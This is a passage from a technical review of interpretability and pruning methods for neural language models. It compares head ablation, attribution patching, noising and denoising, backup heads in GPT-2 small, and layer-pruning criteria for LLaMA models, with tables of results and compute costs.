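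The amount of collective dependence varies greatly between models. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, as mentioned earlier, 85.5 percent of the answers flipped by the group ablation in Qwen-VL 7B needed more than one head, against 35.3 percent in PaliGemma 3B. The paper also reports how often the most influential head flipped the answer by itself:

| Model | Heads in group | Answers flipped by the best single head | Answers flipped by the whole group |
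|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 41.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 9.4% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 26.2% | 75.0% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 58.7% | 95.9% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 18.1% | 88.7% |

In both families with two sizes, the effect is less concentrated in one head in the larger model. The larger models also have larger groups, and their answers may have larger margins, so the table doesn't establish that redundancy grows with size. But even with the same task, replacement value and way of choosing heads, ablating one head at a time would be a much worse guide to the group's role in Qwen-VL 7B than in PaliGemma 3B.

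## Choosing attribution and intervention methods

Ablating a backup head in the intact model correctly shows that the intact model doesn't depend on that head, but it doesn't show what keeps the behaviour going once the name movers are removed. Each causal question needs its own attribution score and its own intervention to confirm the answer.

| Question | Score to start with | Confirming intervention | Error to expect |
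|---|---|---|---|
| Which component matters alone in the intact model? | Attribution patching, or output times gradient | Patch or ablate that component alone | Estimates far too small where attention saturates or effects cancel |
| Which group carries a behaviour? | Average effect within random sets, or a ranking learned from joint patches | Ablate the group jointly, alongside layer-matched groups | Single scores miss redundant members, and large ablations do unspecific damage |
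| What takes over after a removal? | Growth in a component's effect once the primary set is gone | Remove the primary set and hold the candidates at their intact outputs | A wrong primary set, and suppressors that compensate by weakening |
| What can be pruned without harm? | Measured loss on the target task, rescored as pruning proceeds | Remove the whole chosen set and test on realistic data | Unrepresentative test data, and better combinations that the search never tries |

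The weight-gradient norm isn't in the table because it doesn't estimate the effect of any intervention. It worked fairly well on Ye's reversal models, but perhaps only because importance also fell with depth there.

### One component at a time

Kramár and colleagues suggest AtP* for a single pair of prompts. Over many prompts, they suggest attribution patching with the softmax correction for attention heads, and plain attribution patching for MLP neurons, because GradDrop adds little there. For whole layers, they lean towards ordinary patching. Patching a layer makes a larger change than patching a head, so a linear estimate is less reliable, and there are few layers to test.

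Researchers can confirm an estimate by noising or denoising the component. If $M$ is higher when the behaviour is stronger, the two effects differ by

$$\bigl[M(x)-M(x\mid c\leftarrow c(x'))\bigr]-\bigl[M(x'\mid c\leftarrow c(x))-M(x')\bigr].$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between a component's noising and denoising effects is an interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it, including the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it differed more. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15. Two researchers who patch every head exactly could therefore publish very different rankings if one uses noising and the other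 uses denoising.

Running both noising and denoising on 144 heads takes 288 forward passes per prompt instead of 144. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives a rough indication of redundancy without any joint ablation. The difference is negative for the backup name movers, whose noising effects are small because other heads still perform the same function, but it doesn't identify those other heads. Denoising alone doesn't give a better ranking overall, since it assigns scores near zero to the heads that detect the repeated name, which matter only while later heads are also active.

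### Groups and replacements

Testing a claim about a group of components requires ablating them together, but a larger drop in performance doesn't always mean the group is more complete. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues patched the 26 heads of the Mary and John circuit together, the margin between the names fell by about 4.7. Patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so the extra 118 must have included some whose removal raised the margin once the circuit was gone. It is safer to ablate several nested groups rather than one, and to also run the reverse test, which keeps only the group active.

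For backups, Gong and colleagues also compared a circuit with the whole model. They removed the name movers from both and measured the difference between the resulting drops in the margin, so a complete circuit would score 0. A circuit without the backups scored 0.47. Adding the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest lowered the score to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

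But choosing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal, whether or not those effects had grown, did better still, at 0.18. However, a set of heads can make a circuit respond like the model without being the heads that the model uses. In another test, removing these eight heads along with the name movers changed the output probabilities quite differently from removing the documented backups with the name movers (a KL divergence of 0.46, against 0.17 for the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation).

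### A worked procedure for GPT-2 small

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of GPT-2 small's 144 heads support the Mary and John task, including any backup heads. The metric is the margin between the two names. The group sizes below are illustrative, and a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

| Step | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|
| Screen all 144 heads by attribution patching | 4 |
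| Check whether the scores merely follow layer | 0 |
| Patch the 40 highest-scoring heads | 40 |
| Patch 30 random heads from the other 104 | 30 |
| Ablate the leading group and 99 layer-matched groups | 100 |
| Score 141 heads with and without the three name movers | 284 |
| Total | 458 |

The check for depth needs no new runs. The researcher replaces each head's score with its layer's average and sees how much the ranking changes. If it barely changes, the scores mostly rank layers, not individual heads. The scores may still be right, because some layers may matter more than others. The real test is whether attribution patching can compare heads within a layer. Among the heads patched in the next two steps, it should rank the head with the larger measured effect higher in clearly more than half of same-layer pairs.

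Doubtful heads are those near the cut-off and those whose estimates are likely to be distorted by curvature. Zhang and Wang propose computing the reliability score for every head and correcting only the ones it flags. In GPT-2 small, patching all the doubtful heads is simpler and takes less compute than calculating their scores. Patching heads down to rank 40 would catch a head like L4H11, which attribution patching ranked 20 places too low.

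The random sample estimates how many important heads the screen missed. Suppose none of the 30 sampled heads has an effect above the researcher's threshold. If nine of the 104 low-scoring heads were above it, a sample of 30 would miss all of them only 4 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent if eight were. So at 95 percent confidence, as many as eight important heads could remain. That is a weak guarantee, and patching the other 74 heads would show exactly how many there are.

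The leading group might be the ten heads with the largest measured effects. The researcher ablates all ten together, rather than summing their single effects, and does the same for 99 random groups that match the leading group's number of heads in each layer. If no random group lowers the margin as much, a group no different from the controls would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing that result. To find the sign of the interaction, the researcher then compares the fall in the margin from ablating the ten heads together with the sum of the falls from ablating each one alone, using the same replacement values.

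The conditional pass looks for heads outside the primary set that take over when that set is removed. With three name movers as the primary set, 141 candidates remain. The method needs one run of the intact model, one with the name movers removed, and one for each candidate in each of those two states, for a total of $2+2\times141=284$ runs. A researcher who has already ablated every candidate in the intact model, with the same replacement value and the full output saved, needs only 142 new runs. Attribution patching with GradDrop, applied in both states, did nearly as well on this circuit. It takes roughly 50 passes' worth of compute, because GradDrop needs a backward pass for each of the 12 layers in each state.

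Testing every pair of heads would take 10,296 runs per prompt, more than 20 times as many as the whole procedure, and would still miss behaviours that disappear only when three heads are removed. Testing each head alone takes 144 runs. The screening, patching and sampling steps together take 74, so they save little in GPT-2 small, and most researchers would do better to patch every head.

The savings appear in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs, but the same three steps still take 74 passes. The sample gives an even weaker guarantee there, because even with 30 clear results, about 90 of the 984 low-scoring heads could be important. At that size, patching random subsets, as Kramár and colleagues do, is a better use of the same compute because each run provides information about many heads.

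### When there are only 20 components

Gradients have no such advantage in models as small as Ye's. With 20 components, 211 runs cover the intact model, all 20 single ablations and all 190 pairs. Running all 1,140 triples is also feasible. A table of pairs would show which Bloats substitute for one another, which ablating the whole set at once can't do. Ye needed gradients because they were the subject of the study, but a researcher who only wants to know how such a model sorts can leave them out.

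The number of test sequences is the tighter limit. In terms of accuracy $A$, the interaction between two components is

$$I(i,j)=A_i+A_j-A_{ij}-A_{\text{intact}},$$

where the subscripts name the components removed. If each accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points, as it would at 70 percent on 100 sequences, the interaction has an error of about 9.2 points when the four errors are independent. Testing all four models on the same sequences usually reduces this. Using 10,000 sequences reduces it tenfold.

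### Pruning is a different question

Pruning doesn't require an explanation of the model. If either of two heads can do a job, deleting one is a good decision even though it takes part in the behaviour. It would be a mistake to delete both just because deleting either one alone looked harmless.

Rescoring after each removal, as Guo and Sheridan did with gradient norms, guards against this but doesn't guarantee the best set. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, give an example with whole layers. Deleting layer 27 alone did the least damage, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11. Layer 10 was also the best second choice after they deleted layer 27 and tested again. Deleting this pair gave a perplexity of 15.454, but deleting layers 10 and 11 gave a slightly lower 15.428. The difference is tiny for two layers, but it shows why a search should test some combinations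 that a one-at-a-time procedure would never reach.

Rescoring isn't always worth the compute, either. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison on vision models and a small language model. Pruning all at once worked better at low pruning ratios, and pruning in steps worked better at high ones. With a fixed retraining budget, the switch came at a pruning ratio of about 80 percent. The resulting recommendation was to make one large cut first, then many small ones.

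The data used for scoring matter at least as much. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed single blocks from OLMo, an open language model. Removing block 14 lowered accuracy by about 41 percent on maths instructions and by about 1 percent on coding ones. They also removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, choosing layers by their effect on accuracy. The pruned model averaged 65.0 percent over eight benchmarks when the scoring data came from all eight, and 50.2 percent when the data came from C4, a collection of general web text.

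A layer's score should also reflect the change that will be made to it. Most layer scores measure the effect of removing a whole layer, but many pruning methods remove only some of its weights. *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning* (Marini, 2026) studied a scheme that zeroes two of every four weights. Shapley values based on pruning layers this way were better at identifying which layers to protect than values based on deleting them. When Marini pruned Llama 2 7B by weight magnitude, leaving two of its 32 blocks unpruned reduced perplexity by around two-thirds compared with pruning them all.

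### Comparisons of pruning criteria

Hinostroza and colleagues compared several criteria for choosing which layers to remove from LLaMA-3-8B under the same conditions. With each criterion, they removed a quarter of the model and recomputed the scores after every removal. "Taylor" uses gradients to estimate the change in loss, and cosine similarity measures how little a layer changes the direction of its input. Accuracy and perplexity are measured directly with the layer removed.

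| Criterion | Average accuracy, scored on each task's own data (%) | Average accuracy, scored on mixed data (%) | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 70.0 | 70.0 | – |
| Taylor | 52.4 | 56.1 | 10.4 hours |
| Perplexity | 54.9 | 47.1 | 4.6 hours |
| Cosine similarity | 59.5 | 60.1 | 9 minutes |
| Accuracy | 67.5 | 65.0 | 4.6 hours |

Measured accuracy was easily the best metric, and its advantage seems to come from measuring the quantity the researchers wanted to preserve. Using an intervention doesn't explain the advantage by itself, because perplexity also involves one and did worse than cosine similarity in both settings.

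On five of the eight benchmarks, the Taylor method's accuracy was identical whether it used the task's own data or the mixture. It probably removed the same layers both times, so it picked up little that was specific to the task. Its running time is surprising, since one forward and one backward pass per example should take far less compute than removing each layer in turn. The implementation may be the cause, but gradient methods clearly aren't always faster in practice.

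Fine-tuning after pruning can make the criterion for choosing which layers to remove almost irrelevant. Hinostroza and colleagues found that even random removal was competitive after they removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the model. The criterion mattered again when they removed half the layers. Accuracy-based pruning then scored 42.2, cosine similarity 31.2 and random removal 20.5, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

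Set-based scores help most when pruning is severe. Ding and colleagues trained a small network to predict how well a model performs without any given set of layers, then used it to estimate Shapley values. These are perplexities on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia text:

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 3 layers removed | LLaMA-2-7B, 9 removed | LLaMA-3-8B, 9 removed | LLaMA-3-8B, 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
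| Shortened-LLaMA (Taylor and perplexity scores) | 16.7 | 82.0 | 5,928 | 15,139 |
| SLEB (iterative removal) | 14.2 | 27.5 | 63.8 | 126.9 |
| Shapley estimates | 14.7 | 24.6 | 45.3 | 304.5 |

SLEB, which doesn't score sets, already achieves most of the improvement over Shortened-LLaMA. Shapley estimates usually improved on SLEB by a smaller amount. They did worse than SLEB in the last column, but beat it on two other text collections at the same setting.

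Evidence on pruning heads is less clear. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranked GPT-2's heads by Shapley values that include pairwise interactions. At pruning rates up to 12 percent (about 17 heads), removing heads at random sometimes worked better than using this ranking. Removing most heads individually does little damage, so a random choice is often harmless at that rate. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) found that pruning heads in the top layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B preserved performance better than pruning them in the bottom layers. Depth alone is therefore a useful baseline that a head score should beat to be worth computing.

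Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, used single-head ablations to decide which weights to protect. They compared this method with Wanda, which ranks weights by their size and the size of their inputs. With 20 percent of the weights removed, Llama-3-8B scored 70.8 percent on a set of science questions using the ablation method and 43.9 percent using Wanda. On school maths problems, the ablation method did worse, with 65.4 percent against Wanda's 72.1. The measurements look noisy, because Wanda's maths score was lower, at 59.5 percent, when only 10 percent of the weights were removed.

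At 50 percent, Llama-3's perplexity reached 428 with the ablation scores and 56 with Wanda. Sheth and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to the way they scored MLP blocks, which was to give each block the average score of the attention heads in its layer. The importance of attention layers is a poor guide to the importance of MLP layers in other models as well. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites earlier work in which Mistral's accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed above 60 percent with up to 12 attention layers removed but fell below 30 percent with four MLP layers removed.

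### Published guidance on gradients and interventions

The case for using gradients in large models rests on compute and on how researchers use the results. Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching for small components because these are numerous and tend to behave more linearly. Researchers who can tolerate missed components can skip the paper's random-subset test, and those who can also tolerate false positives can sometimes skip directly patching the highest-scoring components. More exact gradient methods soon become impractical. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients with a separate path for each component would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with at least 8 billion parameters.

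Ye argues the opposite, that claims about circuits should require causal validation, partly because gradients should work best on small algorithmic tasks, so their failure there suggests worse failure in language models. The evidence doesn't support that inference, because Ye tested weight-gradient norms, and attribution patching, a different gradient-based method, estimates the effects of most heads in pretrained models fairly well.

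A stronger reason for requiring interventions applies even when gradients are accurate. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a group includes interactions that can't be found by measuring one component at a time. Zhang, Zheng and Wang, whose method makes single-component estimates more accurate, likewise caution that a low error on those estimates doesn't imply a faithful circuit. Patching heads one by one is therefore enough to show that certain heads have large individual effects, but the claim that those heads together produce the behaviour needs an experiment on the whole group.
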